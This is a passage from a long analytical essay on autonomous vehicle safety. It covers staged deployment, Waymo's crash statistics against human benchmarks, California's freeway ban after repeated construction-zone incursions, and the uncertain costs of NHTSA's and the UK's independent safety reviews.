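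Rapid improvement without mass release looks more plausible than it did in 2017. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 270 million miles without a human driver, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year, and the company reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). This strengthens the case for a limited release, because Waymo gained this experience on public roads, and weakens the case for putting barely better cars on general sale.

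Other critics question what early release should be compared with. Chase, in *Statement of Advocates Cathy Chase for Senate Commerce Driving Innovation Hearing*, argues that proven measures could already prevent or reduce the severity of most crashes. If such measures halved deaths, early and later release would each save half as many lives. Early release would still save more, but its smaller advantage would be less reason to accept a serious risk.

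### Limiting what each stage can lose

The simplest limit is on fleet size. Suppose a new self-driving car is five times as dangerous as human drivers and nobody knows it. A pilot fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would kill about three people a year, while human drivers covering the same distance would kill about one every two years. If the same kind of car did 1% of US driving, it would kill about 2,000 people a year instead of 400. US law has used such a cap. RAND described an exemption from federal vehicle standards that let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

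Regulators can also require companies to complete each stage before moving to the next. Under rules that California approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for deployment, as Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, and must provide a safety case.

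The mileage requirement is a very weak test of safety. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only crash rates above about 30 times the human rate, at 95% confidence. The safety case must therefore provide most of the justification for moving to the next stage.

Operators limit the conditions in which their vehicles run, as well as the number of vehicles. Before November 2026, Waymo carried passengers on freeways in only five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A letter from Huneycutt (2026) at California's utilities regulator shows that the company also had to seek approval in the state for an updated passenger safety plan covering new areas and for a new type of vehicle.

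Remote support can limit harm once something goes wrong. California's rules require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Like the remote recovery in the fire-scene example, these measures depend on a working network.

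### A pause in practice

Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after several robotaxis drove into freeway sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). It then recalled 3,871 vehicles and kept them off freeways until it had updated their software, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides in late July.

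On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. Another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. Sataua reports that the ban will stay until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo said the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

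The regulator acted on a warning sign before anyone was injured, and it restricted only the conditions in which the problem arose, so service on city streets continued. But the same fault had recurred about three months after the company resumed service, so the evidence for resuming was inadequate. To claim with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 encounters with closures without a wrong entry. It could collect many of these with specialists behind the wheel, as Waymo is now doing on freeways, before passengers return.

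### How fast a fleet can grow

After a period without accidents, an operator must decide how much larger the next stage can be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give a way to calculate this in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Their "confidence horizon" is how much more driving a fleet can do before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit.

The assessor begins with a prior probability *P* that the car has no dangerous design faults at all. For everything else, the method makes the least favourable assumption, as conservative Bayesian inference always does. With an accident-free record of length *T*, the horizon is then a multiple *k* of *T*:

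| Further driving allowed (*k*) | Prior *P* needed for 90% confidence of no accident | Prior *P* needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times the record | 26% | 50% |
| 1 times | 67% | 82% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% |

Going far beyond the record again takes strong prior confidence, but short extensions need much less, and each one adds to the record.

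The method can serve as an approximation for early trials of ordinary road cars, even though nobody expects them to be faultless. Bishop and colleagues suppose that a decision maker is 80% sure that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence of none during the trial. This gives a *k* of 3. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. The fleet then has 13 car-months of accident-free driving, enough to support another 39 car-months, or just over four months with nine cars. At 10,000 kilometres a month per car, the approximation holds for roughly the first 100 car-months. After that, the small accident rate allowed even for a good car begins to matter.

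A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving increases with the square of time. With a *k* of 5, the fleet can drive until its total is six times what it has driven so far, which happens when the fleet is √6, or about 2.45, times its current age. A clean first year therefore supports only about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. An operator planning a sudden expansion can use this calculation to see how much of its safety margin the expansion would use up.

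This calculation, like the earlier mileage calculations, assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines a move to a setting that is probably easier. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car will do no worse there. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence in the car is 84.4% if it has no earlier record, and about 89.9% if it has 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting. Experience from the old setting helps, but adding more of it cannot replace driving in the new one.

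An accident during the early stages destroys the confidence that the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a car that is supposed to go 100 million kilometres between serious accidents should not have one in its first 100,000.

### Who bears the risk

Nobody knows at the time of release whether a car is already safer than human drivers. If it is, early release lowers the total risk to people on the road today as well as in future, even though some people will die who would otherwise have lived. But suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that the car is 10% safer than human drivers and a 10% chance that it is five times as dangerous. The expected death rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.31 times the human rate. Early release would then raise the expected risk to people on the road today, while most of the benefit would go to people who travel decades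 later.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says RAND's argument raises an ethical question about this transfer of risk between current and future users. Counting lives alone would favor the pilot, since its 1,000 cars add about one expected death in six years, while bringing the whole early path forward by one year saves nearly 29,000 lives by year 50 in the two-path calculation. But the same arithmetic would justify far more dangerous trials, and pedestrians, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part. Pricing their risk with the value of a statistical life does not settle whether anyone may impose it on them.

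A more defensible policy would limit the risk to present road users, however large the future benefit. Koopman doubts that staged driving can do this. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argues that using accident-free miles to justify more miles exposes the public to undue risk, and that releasing software updates in phases has the same problem. A car ten times as deadly as human drivers would have about a 90% chance of driving its first million miles without killing anyone. Koopman would base each expansion on the safety case instead. Before adding cars on freeways, for example, an operator might have to show that its claims about construction zones still hold, even if it has had no crashes.

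### Bad designs and early disasters

RAND's model takes the car's safety as an input, but a regulator has to judge how safe a particular design is. Strigini compares this to certifying an airliner. Most large airliners have had low accident rates, but the regulator has to decide whether a new type will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the defects. Careful development doesn't rule out such defects. Bishop and colleagues mention that early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

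A small first stage limits the damage from a design that fails often, but it does much less against the rarest failures. If a fault causes a fatal crash once in a billion miles, a pilot fleet driving 50 million miles a year has only about a 5% chance of revealing it in the first year. A fleet driving 10 billion miles a year would average ten such crashes a year. If the fault makes thousands of cars fail at the same moment, the operator may see no smaller incident first. Sending each update to a few cars first would catch some faults of this kind, but not one that appears only in a citywide emergency.

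A disaster could also lead to more deaths by turning the public against the technology. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash might bring the industry to a halt and cause "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". Suppose a disaster in year 5 of the early path keeps driverless cars off the road until year 30, when they return at 90% safer. The early path then saves about 195,000 lives, less than half as many as waiting until year 20. Even so, waiting would be the better choice only if the probability of such a backlash were above about 63%, assuming late release carried no such danger.

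So far, serious failures have mainly hurt individual companies. Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly, while Waymo continued to expand. A worse disaster might affect other companies too. Kalra and Groves themselves did not recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver, and their report suggested that "a middle ground" might save the most lives, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

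## Does a good average record vouch for the worst events?

Waymo's safety figures from September 2026 show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Two months later, California called the company's freeway driving an imminent hazard and stopped it. The figures may be accurate and the ban justified, since a fleet can be very good at avoiding ordinary crashes and still handle a rare situation badly.

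### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo counts the crashes in its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It then estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. A crash counts no matter who caused it, and an injury counts whether the person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot.

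| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. This makes little difference, because people drive billions of miles in these cities and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes.

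The human figures start from police crash records and official mileage for the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. One of Waymo's two adjustments raises the human injury rate, because about 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries.

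The other adjustment gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. The resulting human rates range from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The difference in human rates is the main reason Waymo's injury reduction is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles.

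The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the status as unknown if it can't get one in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%, so the conclusion would still hold despite a few mistakes of this kind.

A more basic objection is that the figures pool many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's cars and software make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from old mileage data. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a safety feature such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the cars have prevented so far, but the pooled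 figures are much weaker evidence about a version released last week.

### The insurance institute's check

In July 2026, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published a comparison that handles unreported crashes differently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies. They kept the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, along with the doubtful cases. This left 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

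Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The results differed considerably between cities.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
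| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure means very little because two crashes in so few miles are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Even in San Francisco, the true difference could be anywhere from 4% to 58%.

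The San Francisco comparison also depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Teoh and colleagues used drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mostly in the denser city itself. Their rate for human drivers is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains about 40% of the gap, and the choice of streets probably explains most of the rest. The institute's figures, which don't rely on Waymo's weighting, still show 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

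Injury figures also favor robotaxis because they often drive empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. This bias can't explain the whole result, because airbags in a Waymo deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

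Both studies also suggest that Waymo's cars cause few of the crashes they are in. In Waymo's figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169. The institute found that the cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

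The evidence is strong for ordinary crashes. Two teams using different methods found large reductions, and the remaining types of crash are those a careful driver can do least to prevent. Less common crashes take longer to measure. The institute's data included only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, consistent with a rate anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger data set has nine cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65, which is enough to show a clear improvement.

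### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths on average. At least two fatal crashes in this period involved a driverless Waymo.

The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars and killed a passenger in one of them. An empty Waymo was in the line, but Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that it was not being blamed. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to the federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. The collision threw the rider into the path of another car.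 FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reports that the driver of that car fled before the police caught up.

Comparing these two crashes with the expected three deaths mixes different units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in a crash after 100 miles. The number of fatal crashes involving a Waymo should therefore be compared with how often human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data give 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human-driven vehicles would have about six involvements in 271 million miles.

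The next table shows how the conclusion changes with the count and the benchmark. The last column gives the probability that a fleet no safer than the benchmark would have so few fatal crashes by luck.

| Waymo crashes counted | Human benchmark | Expected | Waymo | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any involvement | Any involvement, IIHS cities | 6 | 2 | 6% |
| Any involvement | US deaths per mile (mismatched units) | 3 | 2 | 43% |
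| Any involvement | Careful drivers, if their rate is a third lower | 4 | 2 | 24% |
| Caused by the Waymo | Caused by the human driver, if that is half of involvements | 3 | 0 | 5% |

The third and fourth rows use invented assumptions, but the questions behind them are real. Teoh and colleagues note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating that average doesn't show that a car drives as well as a person could. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

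Counting only the crashes that a Waymo caused gives a better idea of how well it drives, but the human crashes it is compared with have to be counted the same way. Assigning fault also takes judgement, because a car that stops abruptly in the wrong place may share responsibility for a crash even if the driver behind is legally at fault.

The first row is the fairest comparison of the four. It suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but doesn't prove it, because the true rate could be anywhere from 96% lower to 21% higher. The human benchmark may also be too high, because nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

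A clearer answer could come soon. Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles is the distance needed to prove a 20% improvement. Proving a much larger one takes far less driving. If Waymo's fleet reaches 400 million miles with only three fatal involvements, the 95% interval will just exclude the human rate. With four, the fleet would need about 465 million miles. It drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach 400 million early in 2027.

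A death in Dallas in August 2026 may complicate that count. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had already slowed from 24 miles per hour to about 5, and police found nobody at fault. Dallas is not among the five cities in Waymo's data, but if Waymo adds it, both the death and the city's miles should count.

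Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software doesn't repeat fatal human mistakes, but human crashes can't reveal a fatal mistake that only a driverless car would make.

### Failures that leave no mark on the crash rate

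Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company considers its freeway mileage too small to analyse. Sataua reports that Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. The regulator's complaint was about freeways, so the 82% reduction does not address it.

California's November ban came after Waymo had updated its software and resumed freeway rides. The ban applies to both the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

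The DMV based its decision on the failure of the earlier repair. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding that Waymo had "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite corrective actions. Waymo stressed that nobody had been hurt and said it was working with officials to resume service. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance".

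The lack of injuries is only weakly reassuring. If one wrong entry in 20 hurt somebody, there would still be about an 86% chance that three cars could enter a closure without hurting anyone. The incidents also don't show how dangerous the cars are overall. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and a failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many closures the Waymos handled correctly. The DMV's case is strongest on the narrower point that Waymo's repair did not work.

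Some failures hurt people but aren't counted in the comparison. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. A driver going around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, according to Understanding AI. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, so it would have excluded this one even if it had happened on a surface street.

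Police data don't list vehicles that nobody hit, so including them only for Waymo would make the comparison unfair. But leaving them out omits a kind of harm that driverless cars may cause more often than people do, by stopping where other drivers don't expect it. Delaying a fire engine without touching it doesn't count as a crash either.

Other rare failures do appear in the count, but only as a single injury. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked and ran over his foot. The car then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of the 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Staying put would have been right in the Cruise accident but was wrong in Scottsdale, and an injury rate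 doesn't show that the same cautious behaviour can cause harm.

### When every car has the same fault

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. If one driver misreads a road sign, drivers in other cities are no more likely to misread theirs. The Waymos recalled in June 2026 over freeway construction zones all used the company's fifth-generation driving system, according to eWeek, so a weakness in one car was probably present in thousands of others.

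Waymo had already recalled its software over another shared weakness, cars driving into floods, and in May it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather (SFist, 2026). A storm can expose many cars to the same unfamiliar condition on the same day.

Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, apparently had a larger failure in Wuhan in April 2026. Its cars stopped all over the city, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Two months earlier, Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles. China publishes no crash data for these services, so outsiders can't tell how good its average record was before the failure. Even a precise average would have been little help in estimating the chance of the whole service stopping at once.

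A good average can hide a disaster. Suppose a faulty update had caused 100 extra injury crashes across Waymo's fleet in one afternoon. The total would have risen from 183 to 283, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 72%. Even after one of the worst traffic disasters in US history, Waymo's cars would still have had a far better record than human drivers.

An injury is just as bad whether it happens alone or with 99 others, and 741 fewer injury crashes would still be a great benefit. It is therefore fair to use the average to measure past harm. The average does not help much with predicting future harm, because a record without such a disaster may contain very few occasions on which one could have happened.

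Exposure to power cuts or network failures is better measured in days of service in a city than in miles. Suppose a company has served five cities for two years, or 3,650 city-days, without a citywide failure. The rule from the mileage tests then gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of about one failure per 1,200 city-days. At that upper bound, a company operating in 15 cities would average four or five citywide failures a year. Doubling the number of cars in each city would double the miles without adding any city-days, and it would also double the number of cars that could fail together.

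This calculation is rough because city-days differ greatly in how much they test a fleet, but it explains why hundreds of millions of miles can leave so much doubt about shared failures. The usual intervals around a crash rate do not include that doubt, because they assume crashes happen independently.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement

Waymo uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are safe enough before it releases software. It then uses its crash record to check whether that process worked, and does not present the record as proof of safety. On this point Waymo is closer to its critics than some of its supporters are. The record is a good check on the parts of the safety case that cover frequent crashes, but a poor check on the parts that cover construction closures or power cuts.

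The most useful evidence about rare situations would count encounters as well as failures. A company could report how many active closures, flooded roads and emergency scenes its cars met, how many they handled wrongly, and which software they were running. It would have to find the failures independently of the cars' own logs, for example from road agencies' closure records. A human benchmark would also help, though it would probably require filming ordinary traffic at work sites.

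Shared failures need a different measure, such as the largest number of cars that any single cause has stopped or misdirected at once. Companies could add to the few natural examples by cutting communications to part of a fleet, with staff nearby to move the cars. If a hundred cars all reached safe stopping places in repeated drills under different conditions, that would be better evidence about the next power cut than another 100 million ordinary miles.

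Even the basic crash comparison depends on Waymo choosing to publish its mileage. Teoh and colleagues want the federal government to require every company to report miles by month and place, and to stop companies from redacting whole crash descriptions. They say their own method, reading each description, is unsustainable as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, described Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale." The researchers warn that the result may not apply to other companies. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts nearly all the important details from its crash reports, so outsiders can't make even the basic comparison for its robotaxis.

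## Why reviews cost so much and whether the cost can be forecast

An independent assessor can study crash reports and encounter logs that a company keeps from the public. The assessor's time costs money, and nobody has yet shown how to predict how much time assessing a driverless car will take. When NHTSA estimated the costs of AV STEP, its proposed national programme, it put the average independent assessment at $800,000 and called such costs "largely unknown".

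That is a small fraction of the $550 million that a failure-free road test might cost. But unlike a road test, which has a fixed number of miles, a review has no fixed length, so it could end up costing several times the estimate.

### What makes a review expensive

Reviewers have no agreed point at which to stop. Standards for automated driving set no acceptable level of risk, and NHTSA notes that they don't define how to measure performance either, so a reviewer can always ask for another test. By contrast, an inspector checking that a lift cable can carry a certain load is finished once the cable has carried it. The lack of a stopping point is especially a problem for tail events, because the reviewer is largely looking for things the developer left out. Suppose every 100 hours of searching finds half of the remaining omissions. Finding 50% would take 100 hours, and finding 99% would take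 about 660. Two competent assessors could stop at different points and send bills that differ more than sixfold.

New designs take longer to review than familiar ones. The UK Department for Transport's *Regulatory framework for the safe and responsible self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* (2022) points out that even for ordinary cars, the cost of official approval varies widely with how closely a model resembles earlier ones. A reviewer who knows the previous model can concentrate on the differences. Reviewers of driverless cars can rarely do this, because each developer designs, tests and supervises its cars differently, so they first have to learn how the system works.

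The system also keeps changing. US law lets NHTSA exempt vehicles from federal standards, so that a company can sell a car without a steering wheel, for example. In the past, the agency occasionally set conditions once for the vehicle's whole life. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that this proved impractical for driverless cars, because a small, slow, local service may later gain entirely different capabilities. The agency now reviews the car's current capabilities and issues a separate authorisation that it can amend later. This should shorten the first review, but it also moves some of the work into later years, so the cost of the first review becomes a poorer guide to the total.

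Few people are qualified to do these reviews. AV STEP would have required assessors with specialised experience, and many of the people who know a system best built it, so they can't review it independently. NHTSA hoped the programme would create a broader market for assessments. Until that market exists, developers who want reviews in the same year have to wait or outbid each other.

Company secrecy makes reviews take more hours, because reviewers have to negotiate access to data and then work out what it means. The Department for Transport expected a "severe asymmetry of knowledge" between companies and government, especially in the early years. Secrecy also makes costs harder to forecast. The department could not find out what private firms spend on collecting data, and judged that their costs would be a poor comparison anyway because they collect most of it to improve their products.

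Finally, a review takes longer when it finds a fault. Showing that a car mishandles fewer than one road closure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fails, but about 4,740 if one does. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, they may have to restart the count. NHTSA reports that extensive follow-up with applicants has often lengthened its reviews of driverless vehicles. The reviews that find the most faults are therefore likely to be among the most expensive, and a low cost may only mean that the review was not thorough.

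The effects of these causes tend to multiply. If an unfamiliar design, poor access to data and a serious fault each doubled the hours, the review would take eight times as long as a simple one. Most reviews might then cost about what was estimated while a few cost far more, much as a few of the cars' failures do far more harm than the rest.

### How NHTSA arrived at its figures

For most of the application, NHTSA listed the tasks, estimated how many hours each would take and multiplied the hours by average US hourly pay plus benefits. The rates ranged from $34.04 for an administrator to $120.64 for a lawyer, with engineers at $84.74.

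| Part of the application | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic forms | 207 | $17,501 |
| Location forms (an average of 1.3 per application) | 189 | $16,227 |
| Permission to modify existing vehicles (one application in 15) | 15 | $1,516 |
| Description of how the cars operate | 286 | $26,676 |
| Data governance plan | 210 | $19,511 |
| Working with the assessor | 304 | $25,301 |
| Assessor's fee, averaged over all applicants | no estimate | $400,000 |
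| Total | 1,211 | $506,732 |

The assessor's fee makes up nearly four-fifths of the total and is the only item without an estimate of hours. The agency based the fee on its experience outside automated driving and on data about similar assessments in other industries. The only example it cited was a 2016 paper on safety-case fees from Ireland's energy regulator. An order in the Irish Statute Book shows that these fees are for assessing safety cases under the country's petroleum safety rules.

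Petroleum was a sensible place to look because its regulators have long experience of reviewing safety cases, but an automated vehicle, unlike a gas well, may get new driving software every few months. The proposal also doesn't show how the agency got from the Irish fees to $800,000. At the agency's own rate for engineers, that sum would buy about 9,400 hours, or four and a half years of one person's work. At an assumed consultant's rate of $300 an hour, it would buy about 2,700 hours. It is hard to judge whether the price was reasonable without knowing how much work the agency expected the review to take.

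The $400,000 in the table is an average, not a discounted price. NHTSA assumed that half of the applicants would have paid $800,000 for an assessment even without AV STEP, so it counted that cost only for the other half. A firm that had to buy an assessment would have spent about $907,000 on its application, while a firm that already had one would have spent about $107,000. No applicant would have paid close to the published average. Averaging this way is a normal way to estimate what a regulation adds to an industry's costs, but the result is a poor estimate of what a review costs.

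The agency also gave a single fee for two rather different reviews. AV STEP would have admitted test cars with or without a trained person ready to take over. The proposal called for a more rigorous assessment of cars without one, since no human would be there to catch the software's mistakes. These are also the cars whose rare failures matter most.

### The price of changes and of trouble

After admission, each company would have paid an average of $212,138 a year for quarterly reports, reports of traffic offences and changes, partial reassessments, and requests to amend its terms. This average, too, combines cars with and without a person ready to take over. Based on the agency's figures for each type of report, the annual cost would be about $190,000 for cars with such a person and $234,000 for cars without one.

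NHTSA expected each company to report one significant change a year, and half of those changes to need a partial reassessment. It estimated that a partial reassessment would cost $100,000, one-eighth as much as a full one, so the expected cost was $50,000 per company per year. It did not explain why it chose one-eighth. A retrained driving model might cost far more than that to reassess, and a new camera mount might cost less.

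The number of changes is just as uncertain. Waymo's crash reports over about ten months appear to involve three software versions. If each had needed a partial reassessment, the company would have paid $300,000, six times the annual allowance. This might overstate the cost, because the agency planned to agree with each company in advance on which changes the company had to report, and a broad first assessment would have covered more of those changes.

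The agency estimated its own work at 953 hours and $102,748 per application, followed by 329 hours and $35,237 a year for each company in the programme. Each application would therefore take one person about half a year. That is plausible if officials mainly read the assessor's summary report and ask questions about it, but it would leave them little time to search for a hazard that both the developer and the assessor had missed.

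NHTSA did not estimate what applicants would spend answering those questions. It said the cost depended on how thorough the application was, how complex the operation was and how quickly the company responded. It also left out the cost of resolving any later safety concerns, because it could not predict how often they would occur or what would fix them. It did not account for rejected applications because it lacked data.

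Each of these omissions is reasonable on its own, but the omitted costs are the ones that rise when somebody finds a serious flaw. The estimate is roughly the price of an application in which nothing goes wrong, so it is least useful for the systems that most need a review.

### Why the programme never tested the estimate

The agency expected an average of five applications a year. It started with the 42 companies that had reported crashes involving automated driving, raised the number to 60 to allow for other firms and future growth, and assumed that one in 12 would apply each year. On that basis, the programme would have cost companies and government about $7.3 million a year, or $50.8 million over seven years.

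In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew the proposal. Its main reason was that it had wanted to oversee "a substantial volume" of automated driving, but comments suggested that participation would be "minimal" (quoted in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, had warned that for most potential applicants the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit. Another industry group, the ACES Mobility Coalition, saw no meaningful safety benefit.

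In other comments, the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) had suggested replacing state and local rules with federal ones to attract more companies, but commenters disagreed about how far this should go. Some were also concerned about relying on independent assessors, which the agency considered essential to the plan. *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, adds that NHTSA thought its newer initiatives, including a wider exemption programme, would serve its aims better.

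A car that meets existing federal standards can already operate without the agency's approval, so its maker had little reason to volunteer for even a cheap review. The withdrawal therefore does not show that $800,000 was too high or that reviews are not worth buying. Making the programme compulsory would have settled how many companies took part, but the cost of each review would have been just as uncertain. The main loss for forecasting that cost is that AV STEP never produced a completed assessment whose actual cost could be compared with the estimate.

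NHTSA may eventually make part of the work more predictable through performance requirements for automated driving, which it began to develop in March 2026. It says these requirements must be objective and come with objective tests. Reviewers would then know when to stop checking the situations that the tests cover, but they would still have to decide how long to look for rare situations that the tests leave out.

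### The British estimate

The UK government faced the same question in July 2022, when it assessed the plans that became the Automated Vehicles Act. The Department for Transport gave no total for costs or benefits because later regulations would set most of the requirements.

It did, however, expect the application fee and the cost of developing a safety case to be similar to the cost of type approval. Type approval, the existing process for certifying a new model of car, costs about £100,000 to £150,000. That sum covers official testing and paperwork but not the manufacturer's test equipment or facilities. Most of it pays for examiners' time at £89 an hour, so £150,000 buys at most about 1,700 hours.

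Type approval seems a poor match for the job. The same document explains that the international standards behind it do not cover driving behaviour, which is why the government wanted a new process. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *A Regulatory framework for the safe and responsible self-driving vehicles* (2022) accepted that the department could not give a total at that stage. But the committee, which checks the evidence behind government proposals, asked how representative the type-approval figures were, since approving automated vehicles could be considerably more complex. It also asked for a closer look at faults that spread to many cars at once, for example through a software update.

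A bus operator's licence, which cost £209, was the nearest comparison for licensing companies to operate cars with nobody in charge on board. The department thought the actual cost would be higher and might approach the cost of authorising the vehicle itself, which is about 700 times £209.

The department had just as much trouble predicting how many companies would apply. Multiplying its three possible counts by £150,000 shows how much this matters:

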